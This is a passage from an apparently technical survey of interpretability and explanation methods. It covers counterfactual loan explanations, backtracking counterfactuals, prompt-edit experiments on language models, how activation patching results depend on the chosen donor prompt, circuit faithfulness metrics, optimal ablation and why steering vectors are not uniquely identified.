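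Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that a preference for coarse causes can recommend nearly empty explanations. Sophie might also peck if someone fed her, tickled her chin or stimulated her cerebellum. The most general cause of her pecking would then be "a red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation", and ultimately "anything that would make her peck", which is the same kind of cause as a same-output set.

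One reply is that proportionality applies only within a chosen range of possibilities, so tickling is irrelevant if we are considering only colours. Choosing a site restricts the range in the same way, but the states within the site may still have nothing in common apart from their effect. Yablo quotes W. V. Quine on a cat that jumps onto a roof because it wants to be there. The brain states that would count as this desire form a "gerrymandered range" with no manageable anatomical description, and their relation to the roof is what they share.

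"Red" is a useful description because we can check it before Sophie reacts, unlike "whatever makes Sophie peck" or "whatever makes the model answer 'John'". To predict the effect of an untested state, we need a description of the set that is independent of the output, such as a threshold along a direction in activation space. Proportionality also takes the description of the effect as given, and Eberhardt, Fang and Zhang (2024) argue in *Proportionality and the Effect-of-Cause Question* that it leaves open how fine that description should be.

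The more serious worry for interpretability is that a good coarse cause can explain why an output occurred without explaining how the system produced it. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, compare the loss of detail to lossy compression, which discards differences that someone has judged insignificant. Those differences may be what a researcher studying the mechanism wants to understand.

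Counting "any state with this output" as a single cause can leave out what earlier causes did. In an old puzzle about chains of causes, a dog bites a bomber's right hand, so he presses the detonator button with his left, and the bomb explodes. The bite explains why he used his left hand, but the explosion required only that he press the button with either hand. "He pressed the button" is the proportional cause of the explosion, but it omits the bite's effect. Similarly, an early component of a network can determine which of several states with the same output occurs, without affecting the output. Tracing the computation from the input onwards requires knowing the particular state.

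*Autonomy generalised* calls this kind of independence partial because, once we know the higher-level facts, some lower-level details stop mattering while others still matter. In the simplified model of head 9.9, we can work out the head's full effect on the logit difference from the amount a alone, but not whether the head raised the logit of "Mary" by 2 or lowered that of "John" by 2.

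## How do explanations that change the input choose their comparison?

Counterfactual explanations start with a desired output, such as loan approval, and look for an input that would have produced it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed them for automated decisions because the people affected can use them without understanding the model. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and would have offered it at £45,000. The £45,000 figure comes from a search among all the inputs that lead to approval, so the reference is output-matched by design, although it consists of inputs rather than internal states.

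Let F be the whole model, from input to output. Wachter and colleagues find the counterfactual x′ by solving

min over x′, max over λ: λ(F(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

x is the actual input and y′ is the wanted output. The squared term measures how far the model's output at x′ is from y′, and d measures how far x′ is from x. λ weights the squared term. Because the formula maximises over λ, any miss would carry an infinite penalty, so the solution is the closest input to x that gives y′. In practice, the search raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′.

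Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating the distance d by dividing the size of the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), then adding up the results. The MAD is the typical gap between a person's value and the median, so a £5,000 change in income counts for less if incomes vary widely. Adding up the changes this way also favours explanations that change only a few features.

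### Two ways to get the same loan

Suppose a lender computes a score, in thousands of pounds, as income minus 1.5 times debt, and approves loans at a score of 30. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and a debt of £10,000 scores 15. Raising the income to £45,000 gives 45 − 15 = 30, and clearing the debt gives 30 − 0 = 30. Both changes reach the target score, so the squared term is zero for both and only the distance can rank one above the other.

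| People in the data | MAD of income | MAD of debt | Distance if income rises by £15,000 | Distance if the applicant clears the debt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | £10,000 | £4,000 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Group B | £5,000 | £8,000 | 3.0 | 1.25 |

With group A, the explanation is that the applicant earned too little, while with group B it is that the applicant owed too much, even though the lender's formula, the applicant and the wanted output are the same. If we keep group A's scales but use Euclidean distance, which favours small changes to several features, the closest input combines about £11,000 more income with about £2,650 less debt.

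*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, a 2019 paper, calls scaling features by their variation in the data "somewhat arbitrary" from the applicant's point of view. The variation in other people's debts is a poor guide to how hard it would be for this applicant to pay off £10,000.

Wachter and colleagues saw the same effect in a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what inputs would have given each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, unscaled Euclidean distance gave a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. The MAD-weighted distance kept the grade average at 3.1 and lowered the exam score to 34. For another student, the unscaled version proposed an impossible grade average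 of −1.6.

Once the search returns an input, comparing it with the actual input is an ordinary input-matched comparison. But the output alone does not determine which input the search returns.

### Returning several answers

The freedom to choose a distance measure matters when the person giving the explanation has something to hide. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The model would approve her loan if she were a man earning €28,000, or if she were 31 with a permanent job and €26,000. The first option changes two features and the second changes three, so the first is closer if we count features. With Euclidean distance on rescaled features, the second is slightly closer (1.025 versus 1.044). A lender could look at both results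 and then report the measure that selects the explanation without gender. Hinns and colleagues found that auditors would struggle to detect this, because legitimate choices of procedure often affected the usual quality measures more than cherry-picking did.

A counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that the decision depends on race, but Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the decision is independent of race. They used the same network for all students, yet their counterfactuals under the MAD-weighted distance changed the race of the Black students but not of the white students.

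The usual remedy is to return several counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues suggest collecting the different solutions that the search finds from random starting points. DiCE, the method introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019), rewards variety directly. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) gives its objective, which it minimises over a whole set of counterfactuals x′₁, x′₂ and so on:

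sum over i of [loss(x′ᵢ) + λ₁ d(x, x′ᵢ)] − λ₂ det(K)

The loss penalises counterfactuals that fail to change the decision, and d keeps them close to the actual input. K is a matrix of similarities between the counterfactuals, and its determinant, det(K), is near zero when two of them are almost the same. For two counterfactuals a distance D apart, with similarity 1/(1 + D), the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + D)². The two loan explanations are 4 apart on group A's scales, which gives 0.96, while two that were 0.1 apart would give 0.17.

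A diverse set of counterfactuals is still a small sample, and its contents depend on the method. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that even very similar methods produce clearly different counterfactuals, and recommends pooling the results of several. *CEL* (2026), a benchmark of 14 methods on 18 datasets, found that no method was best on every criterion. Wachter's method found counterfactuals close to the original input, but some were unlike the real data.

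### "Even if" explanations

A semifactual describes a change that would have left the output unchanged. *Even if* (2022) gives the example of an application that the bank would have rejected even if the applicant had earned $500 more a month and had no second credit card. The reference is again output-matched, but y′ is now the actual output.

Semifactuals can suggest what did not matter much. In an example from *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), someone who asked for $70,000 learns that the bank would have refused even $10,000, so the size of the loan was probably not the main obstacle. But a semifactual shows only that one particular change was not enough to alter the outcome. The invented lender above would still refuse the applicant after a £14,000 rise in income, which gives a score of 29, even though every extra pound raises the score. Large changes are therefore more informative,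 but *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) notes that seeking large changes conflicts with changing few features, which makes the explanation easier to understand.

Semifactuals are more useful alongside counterfactuals. *Even if Explanations* (2023) describes psychological experiments about Philip, who has an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae. He would still have had the reaction if he had chosen the banana split, but not if he had chosen the cheesecake. Together, these facts suggest that the cause is something the sundae and the banana split share and the cheesecake lacks.

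### What would have been different upstream?

Wachter and colleagues change some features and hold all the others constant. Outside the model, though, a higher income might also lead to higher savings, which the lender may take into account. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) distinguishes two ways of handling such links. An intervention overrides whatever normally determines a variable and leaves everything upstream unchanged. A backtracking counterfactual keeps every causal law in place and attributes the change to differences upstream.

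In the firing squad example, a court orders an execution, the captain signals, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. We can ask what would have happened if the first rifleman had not shot. If we intervene on him alone, perhaps by imagining that his rifle jams, the second rifleman still shoots and the prisoner still dies. If we backtrack, we infer that he received no signal, because he always obeys, and that the court therefore gave no order. In that case the second rifleman did not shoot either, and the prisoner is alive.

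Backtracking can also have many solutions. Let X = U, Y = X + V and Z = X + Y + W, where U, V and W are background conditions. Suppose U = 1, V = 1 and W = −1, so X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2. Setting Y to 3 by intervention leaves X at 1 and gives Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Backtracking instead changes the background conditions so that U + V = 3. Changing only V also gives Z = 3, but changing only U raises X to 2 and gives Z = 2 + 3 − 1 = 4, and splitting the change equally between U and V gives Z = 3.5. "Had Y been 3" is therefore ambiguous in the same way as setting total cholesterol to medium. Von Kügelgen and colleagues resolve this with a probability distribution over alternative background conditions. The distribution can favour those closest to the actual ones, so the answer again depends on a choice of distance.

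Activation patching is an intervention, since it overwrites a site's state regardless of the prompt. Running a model on an edited prompt is closer to backtracking, because only the input changes and the network's computation is left unaltered.

### Editing prompts to explain a language model

*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) applies counterfactual explanations to language models, whose output may be a whole document, so researchers first have to decide which behaviour they want to explain. Asking the model for a counterfactual is unreliable. *LLMs Don’t Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* found that models usually suggested edits that changed their answer but were far larger than necessary. When asked for minimal edits, they usually suggested edits too small to change the answer.

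*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates the search with a system called CHIVE. It samples 30 responses to each prompt, and most of the prompts come from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 flags an unexpected behaviour and writes a yes/no question that defines it. An agent then tests possible causes by editing the prompt, usually 10 to 15 times, and sampling 30 new responses after each edit. A separate model answers the same yes/no question for every response, and a judge checks whether the experiments support the explanation.

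In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B explained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. The explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the true range is 2 to 11.

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
| --- | --- |
| None | about 87% |
| Rename max and min to a and b | about 3% |
| Rename only max, to a | about 17% |
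| Rename only min, to offset | about 7% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | about 57% |
| Remove the surrounding code | about 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what max and min do | about 73% |

Several different edits nearly eliminate the error. The error depends mainly on both names suggesting the limits of a range, but no single edit is enough to show this. Removing the surrounding code is a semifactual, since the error remains, and this counts against the idea that the code misled the model.

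Karvonen and colleagues used such experiments to test whether interpretability tools help another language model predict what an edit will do. A claim counted as true if the edit it described had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. They kept claims with a concrete mechanism, a reproducible result and an edit that changed only one thing, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma. Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions, it could make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labelled features.

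None of the tools improved AUROC, the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one (0.5 is chance). Opus scored 0.814 from the conversation alone, 0.810 with the activation oracle, 0.808 with the natural-language autoencoder and 0.812 with the sparse autoencoder. GPT-5.5 did not benefit either, and Gemini-3.1-Pro fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder.

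The tools usually picked up both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. In one case, Gemma had copied the channel name "xqc" from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

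The result applies only to reading activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded patching and steering, which intervene on activations, because these would come close to running the experiment that the predictor was meant to forecast. Predictions from the conversation alone were also good, and nobody knows how much a perfect tool could improve on them. Even so, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive.

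They also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. Both improved, but when trained on the same data, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The predictions therefore apparently did not require access to the target model's internal states. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has since used CHIVE to generate training data from Qwen3.6-27B.

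### Why a successful edit does not locate the cause inside the model

An input edit usually changes many internal states at once, and some of those changes may have no effect on the output. Suppose a network copies an input x, which is 0 or 1, to two sites, so that h1 = x and h2 = x. The table shows four rules it could use to compute the output, all of which give 1 when x = 1. We then either change x to 0, or leave x at 1 and patch in one site's state from the run with x = 0.

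| Rule for the output | Output after editing x | Output after patching h1 alone | Output after patching h2 alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| h2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| h1 AND h2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h1 OR h2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Editing the input flips the output in every case, so we cannot tell from the edit whether h1, h2 or both caused the flip. Reading the two states doesn't help either, because they are the same under all four rules. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove more generally that if two causal models give every variable the same value under all background conditions, they agree on every backtracking counterfactual, even when X causes Y in one and Y causes X in the other.

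An edit rules out any site whose state it leaves unchanged. In Gemma's case, this excludes the positions before the first renamed parameter, but most later positions remain candidates. The error could arise where the model first reads the names as limits, or much later, when it writes its summary of the range. Patching states from a run with the renamed parameters into the original run, one site at a time, could help separate these possibilities. The researcher would still have to choose which successful edit should supply the states.

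## How do activation patching results change with the comparison?

An activation patch can reveal only differences between the donor and the recipient. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which is in English, is about the Colosseum and concerns a location. Zeroing a site could change the answer if the site carries any of this information, whereas a well-chosen donor changes one piece of it and keeps the rest.

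| Donor | What changes | What stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The Louvre is in" | the landmark, and with it the answer | the language and the kind of fact |
| "Il Colosseo è dentro" | the language | the landmark and the kind of fact |

Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will miss any component that signals that the answer should be a country.

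If we replace the Louvre prompt with any prompt that the model completes with "Paris", the donors might include "The capital of France is" and "Helen of Troy ran away with". These differ from the Colosseum prompt in subject, length and kind of fact, and any of those differences could explain a change in the output. The prompts also no longer line up word for word, so it is unclear which position in the donor should supply the state for "Colosseum".

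But mixed donors can help show whether a site carries the answer itself, which the Louvre prompt alone cannot. The Louvre donor's state might carry "the Louvre" or "Paris", and later layers could turn either into the same answer. If a site pushes the output towards "Paris" with every donor, including the one about Helen, it probably carries something about the answer, since the donors have little else in common.

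### Random noise or another prompt

Some early patching experiments used a noisy version of the same prompt instead of a second prompt. In a 2022 study of factual recall, Kevin Meng and colleagues added random noise to the vectors for a prompt's subject, then tested which states from the clean run restored the answer. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with replacing the subject with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

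"Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models" compares two ways of corrupting the subject of a prompt, adding noise and replacing its tokens, on 145 pairs of facts. It patches the MLP outputs of GPT-2 XL at the last token of the subject, five layers at a time. Noise produced a clear peak in the patching effect around layer 16, which had suggested that the model recalls facts there. With token replacement, the peak almost disappeared. When the number of layers patched together was varied, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, token replacement gave the sharper peak, so noise doesn't always exaggerate localisation.

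Results from the names task suggest one reason for the difference. On ordinary sentences, GPT-2 small's name mover heads place an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the two names swap roles and the heads work as before. If noise obscures the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other.

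Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean states of the S-inhibition heads, which influence the name movers. Recovery was 1.04 after token replacement but only 0.49 after noise, where 1 is full recovery. The donor states were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the recipients. Noise apparently disrupted other parts of the computation that the restored heads depend on. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states unlike those in training, and they recommend token replacement where possible.

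The choice of words to replace also matters. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", only one of the three name movers stood out from the other heads. When they instead corrupted the two names in the opening clause, almost every version of the method found all three. Name movers copy the names themselves, so a donor with different names is more likely to reveal them than one with the same two names in different roles.

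### Why faithfulness scores vary

The same problem affects tests of whole circuits. Researchers measure a circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and checking how much of the original behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for the names task recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied the test and obtained scores for the same circuit from below 0%, where the ablated model prefers the wrong name, to above 100%.

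Replacing the outside states with those from one random sentence generally gave lower scores than replacing them with an average over many sentences. Ablating individual connections between components gave higher scores than ablating whole components. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which ablated connections at the specified token positions, had a median score well above 100%.

A circuit's score, which is its logit difference divided by the full model's, also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Wang and colleagues averaged the differences before dividing, which here gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to about 138%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data, with some prompts scoring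 in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores that high probably come from prompts where the full model's logit difference is close to zero. The circuit reproduced the behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts.

Better measurement may not settle which circuit is right, because the answer can depend on the comparison even when the model's program is known. Miller and colleagues tested this on tiny transformers compiled from known programs. One of them computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. Copying in that connection's value from another input therefore changes nothing, but setting the value to zero removes information the program needs.

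Earlier researchers had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit, but had tested search algorithms that copied states from other inputs, and these algorithms seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit by the same kind of replacement that the algorithms used, all three could recover it perfectly.

In the names task, zeroing activations can reveal the mechanism that decides that a name should come next. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences preserves that mechanism's output, because all of the sentences need a name, and reveals how the model chooses between the names. The two circuits differ because they explain different parts of the task.

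### The alternatives in a benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller et al.) also treats the alternative prompt as largely defining the task. For example, if the alternative replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the correct name over a random name rather than simply producing the correct name.

Some of the alternatives preserve the answer, as changing the colour in the salmon question did. Others change the answer without changing the facts. For example, reordering the options in a question about how tigers get their stripes moves the correct answer, "from its parents", from D to B. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* likewise uses separate donors to change the correct option's symbol and its content.

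The benchmark's arithmetic prompts show most clearly why the answer alone does not determine the comparison.

| Prompt | Answer | What differs from the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sum of 27 and 64 is: | 91 | nothing (original) |
| The sum of 24 and 64 is: | 88 | first number |
| The sum of 27 and 61 is: | 88 | second number |
| The sum of 42 and 29 is: | 71 | both numbers |
| The sum of 27 and 44 is: | 71 | second number |

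Patching at the position of the first number in an early layer could change the answer to 88 if the donor is "24 and 64". The donor "27 and 61" also has the answer 88, but patching from it cannot change anything at that position, because it is identical to the original prompt up to that point. Specifying only that the donor's answer is 88 therefore doesn't determine whether the patch can have any effect.

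A donor's correct answer may also differ from the model's actual output. Qwen-2.5 0.5B answered every colour question correctly when the options had their usual letters, but only 52% when the letters were random. Grouping such donors by correct answer would not group them by output. When testing for variables such as the position of the correct option, Mueller and colleagues drop every example the model gets wrong.

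### Twelve neurons with an almost constant signal

In a recent demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, the open model Qwen3-32B correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. Removing 18 selected neurons changed the answer to "Simba" and left "Scar" with a probability of 0.24, compared with 0.91 after removing 18 random neurons from the same layers. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asks what such a result establishes. He ran two studies on smaller models, changing MLP neurons only at the last token of the prompt, and did not test Goodfire's neurons.

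In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question, mainly by how much setting them to zero reduced the margin (the correct letter's logit minus the other letter's). He then replaced the same neurons' values in other ways.

| Replacement for the 12 neurons' values | Fall in the margin |
| --- | --- |
| Zeros | 27% |
| Values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
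| Values from a question with the other correct letter | −1% |
| Average values over other capital questions | 0% |

The neurons had almost the same values for every question. Their typical magnitude was 2.53, and they typically deviated from their average by only 0.12. Zeroing them removed a constant that later layers relied on, but there was no sign that they carried information about the particular city or the correct letter.

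The usual checks would not have revealed this. Zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect, and the selected neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to the group's effect. Zeroing the group also reduced the margin by 24% on ten new questions. The claim that these neurons helped the model choose "Paris" is well supported when their activations are compared with zero, but unsupported when they are compared with the same neurons' activations on another capital question. Here, it made no difference whether the donor question had the same answer as the original.

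### From "Scar" to "Simba"

Yavuz's second study used questions that require two steps. Answering "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" requires two facts, that the main character is Simba and that Scar killed Simba's father. The donor was the first-step question alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", whose answer is "Simba".

He wrote 20 such chains and kept, for each model, the 10 or 11 it could answer. For each chain, he selected the 12 neurons that most reduced the model's preference for "Scar" over "Simba" when set to their values from the first-step question. A 100% reduction leaves the two answers tied, and a larger one reverses the preference.

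| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chains flipped by the first-step donor | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Chains flipped by patching 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Typical fall in the margin, first-step donor | 152% | 189% | 182% |
| Typical fall in the margin, donor from another chain | 85% | 92% | 85% |
| Flipped chains with non-overlapping subsets that each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

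The flips also appeared in the models' written answers. With the 12 neurons patched, the answer began with the intermediate name in 9, 9 and 8 chains respectively.

Donors from other chains caused much of the fall, although they had nothing to do with Simba. The estimates are imprecise (for Qwen, the 95% interval runs from 2% to 140%), but part of the fall evidently comes from disrupting "Scar" and does not require information about Simba. Patching from the first-step question did more than disrupt "Scar", typically raising the intermediate answer's logit by 4.1 and lowering the final answer's by 3.7.

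The remaining difference between the two kinds of donor is hard to interpret because they differ in both subject and number of steps. The donor from *The Lion King* is a one-step question about the same film, while the donors from other chains are two-step questions about something else. A one-step question about the Eiffel Tower would help separate the effect of the film from the effect of the number of steps.

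*Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how language models follow conditional rules in their prompts, counts a patch as flipping the answer only if the two candidate answers together keep at least 30% of the probability. This threshold helps avoid mistaking damage for transfer by excluding patches that severely disrupt the output, but a patch that suppresses only one candidate could still pass.

Yavuz also patched all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that flipped the preference had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In many chains, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the preference. The same ambiguity can arise for whole circuits. Non-overlapping subsets were more common when the original preference was weak. They appeared in 13 of 15 chains with a margin below 4 and in 4 of 13 chains with a margin above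 it. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results, and he identified the non-overlapping pairs from the margin without checking what the model would write.

Each successful subset produces a different state after which the model prefers "Simba", so the same-output set has many members. But all of these states combine values from the same two runs. Yavuz varied which neurons to copy but used only one first-step donor per chain, and did not sample the full range of donors with the answer "Simba". "Who is Mufasa's son?" and "Who marries Nala?" have the same answer but rely on different facts, and their states might have flipped more or fewer chains, or required different neurons. The 10 of 11 result therefore supports a claim about a particular donor for each question. It does not give an average over all donors with that answer or show that all of them would work.

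### Choosing the replacement by its effect

One could also ignore donors and look for whatever replacement does the least harm. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, replace a site's state with a single constant, a*, chosen to keep the model's predictions as close as possible to the originals:

a* = argmin over a of E[L(f(a, k(x)), F(x))]

F(x) is the model's normal output on prompt x, and f(a, k(x)) is its output when the site's state is a and everything outside the site is as usual. L measures how far apart the two outputs are, and E averages over the prompts. The constant need not be a state that any prompt produces, because the search selects it based only on the resulting outputs.

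This makes it an output-matched reference whose target is the original output. The method would be uninformative with only one prompt, because the site's actual state already gives a loss of zero, but it becomes informative when the same constant is used for every prompt. If the loss is then close to zero, one state belongs, at least approximately, to the same-output set of nearly every prompt, and the site's variation between prompts hardly affects the result.

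Li and Janson argue that other replacements delete the information at the site and can also "spoof" the model by supplying false information. Suppose a model must choose between two labels, and one site holds the information about which is right. Without that information, the sensible output is 50% for each label, which gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, in their measure. If we instead copy the site's state from an input with the other label, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 100%, and the loss is infinite.

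No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than a*. If the replacement is random, its expected loss is an average of the losses of the constants it might take, which cannot be lower than the smallest of those losses. Mean ablation, which uses the average state as the replacement, achieves the same expected loss as a* if the later computation is linear in the site's state and the loss is squared error.

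Li and Janson compared ablation methods on the names task in GPT-2 small. At the median across attention heads and MLPs, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much loss as replacing activations with zeros, 17.7% as much as using random donors, 33.0% as much as using average states, and 88.9% as much as using matched donors with different names. Spoofing apparently caused most of the loss from zeros and random donors, but little of the loss from matched donors.

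A low loss shows that the model can perform well without the site's information, but not that it normally does. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task, though they doubt that there are many. The constant also cannot explain why the model answered "Mary" rather than "John", because it is optimized to reproduce the original answer.

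In *MIB*, circuits found with optimal constants did about as well as those found with average states and usually worse than those found with matched donors. In GPT-2 small, the distance between the full model's behaviour and that of circuits found by one fast method was 0.30 with optimal constants, 0.29 with averages and 0.03 with matched donors. The benchmark also uses matched donors to score the circuits, which favours circuits found with them. In a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit, the same method identified the true connections slightly better with optimal constants or averages (AUROC of 0.77 and 0.78) than with matched donors (0.73).

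### Averaging over many donors

Using many donors makes a result less dependent on the peculiarities of one prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small, controlled changes when exploring what a component does, and a wide range of prompts when confirming that a circuit is complete. Even an average can be affected by using too few prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the names circuit's faithfulness rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the average states.

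Averaging over donors has the disadvantage that opposite effects cancel. Suppose two donors both have the answer "John", but patching a site from one lowers the recipient's logit difference by 3, while patching it from the other raises the difference by 3. The average effect is zero, although the site matters with either donor. Averaging the absolute effects would give 3.

In practice, scores can also change sign across pairs of prompts and donors. In one entry to the competition in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, researchers found that some connections had positive scores in some samples of a task and negative scores in others. They removed these connections and changed how they selected the rest. The resulting circuits matched the full model closely in most tests but did badly on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, where their distance from the full model was 0.45, compared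 with 0.14 for a standard method. The organisers note that such filtering may suppress components with strong but inconsistent effects, which averaging also hides.

Averaging the donors' states before patching can also produce an outcome that no individual donor would produce. Suppose a site's state is 1 for one donor and −1 for another, and the later layers use its square. Copying either state gives 1, but copying their average, 0, gives 0. Resampling from one donor at a time and averaging the effects avoids this problem. It also keeps the individual results, so researchers can check whether the effects agree.

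## If steering produces the right output, has it found the model's own mechanism?

Steering vectors usually come from average states too. The researcher writes pairs of prompts that differ in one trait, such as formality, and subtracts a site's average state on the informal prompts from its average on the formal ones. One pair might ask the model to draft a professional email about quarterly performance and to text a friend about how the quarter went. With n pairs, the vector is

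v = (1/n) × sum over i of [g(xᵢ⁺) − g(xᵢ⁻)]

where xᵢ⁺ is the formal prompt in pair i and xᵢ⁻ is the informal one. On a new prompt, the researcher replaces the site's state h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), an early version of this difference-of-means method used contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", and averaging over many examples made the vectors more robust.

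The vector is input-matched in origin, since it comes from specified prompts, but researchers usually judge it by the output alone. If they want more formal text, for example, any vector that produces it passes the test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats successful steering as evidence that the representation along that direction causally influences the behaviour. The strength of this evidence depends on how many other vectors or sites would also have worked.

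### Many vectors with one effect

For small changes to the state, we can approximate the rest of the network by its Jacobian J, a matrix with one row for each logit and one column for each number in the state. Each entry is the rate at which that logit changes with that number. If f gives the logits, then

f(h + αv, c) ≈ f(h, c) + αJv

Suppose that Jz = 0 for some other vector z. Then J(v + βz) = Jv + βJz = Jv for any number β, so adding v + βz has the same first-order effect as adding v. The vectors z with Jz = 0 form the null space of J. If it contains anything besides zero, infinitely many steering vectors have the same first-order effect.

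Two steering vectors can point in largely opposite directions and still have the same effect on the output. For example, if a state has three numbers and the readout weights are (1, 1, 0), the output is the first number plus the second. Adding (1, 1, 0), (2, 0, 5) or (2, 0, −5) to the state raises the output by 2 in each case. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. It is about 0.26 between the first two vectors and −0.72 between the last two.

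In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) used this argument to show that outputs do not uniquely determine a steering vector, even up to scale. They then steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at a middle layer, using 50 prompt pairs for each of five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Classifiers scored the text for each trait.

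In their first test, they took a random vector of length 1 at right angles to v, added it to v, and compared the results on 100 new prompts with those from v alone. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random vectors per trait, d averaged about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

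The second test compared v with a vector extracted by another method, which takes the direction along which the states varied most. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32 across the ten cases, but d was below 0.2 in eight of them and below 0.27 in all ten. The lowest cosine was for sentiment in Llama, where d was 0.19.

Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that steering works but conclude that its success alone does not justify saying that a vector represents a concept. The algebra supports this conclusion whenever the null space is large, though the experiments are weaker evidence than they look.

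### Is there a null space?

A matrix with more columns than rows always has nonzero vectors in its null space. But Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that the logit Jacobian has roughly 50,000 rows and only 2,000 to 8,000 columns, so its exact null space may contain only zero. As with same-output sets, when we compare less of the output, more activation changes can leave the compared part unchanged. If we judge steering by a single trait score, at least 4,095 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions are null to first order on any one prompt.

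Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the Jacobian's effective rank is low, so only a few directions have much effect. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) supports this with exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, computed one token at a time. From the first layer to the last, the effective rank was 6.7 out of 4,096.

But they also report the ratio between how much each layer stretches its most and least stretched directions. This ratio ranged from roughly a hundred to a million, and it would be infinite if a layer erased any direction completely. The null space is therefore probably approximate. A vector in it has little effect for its length, but a long enough one could still change the output.

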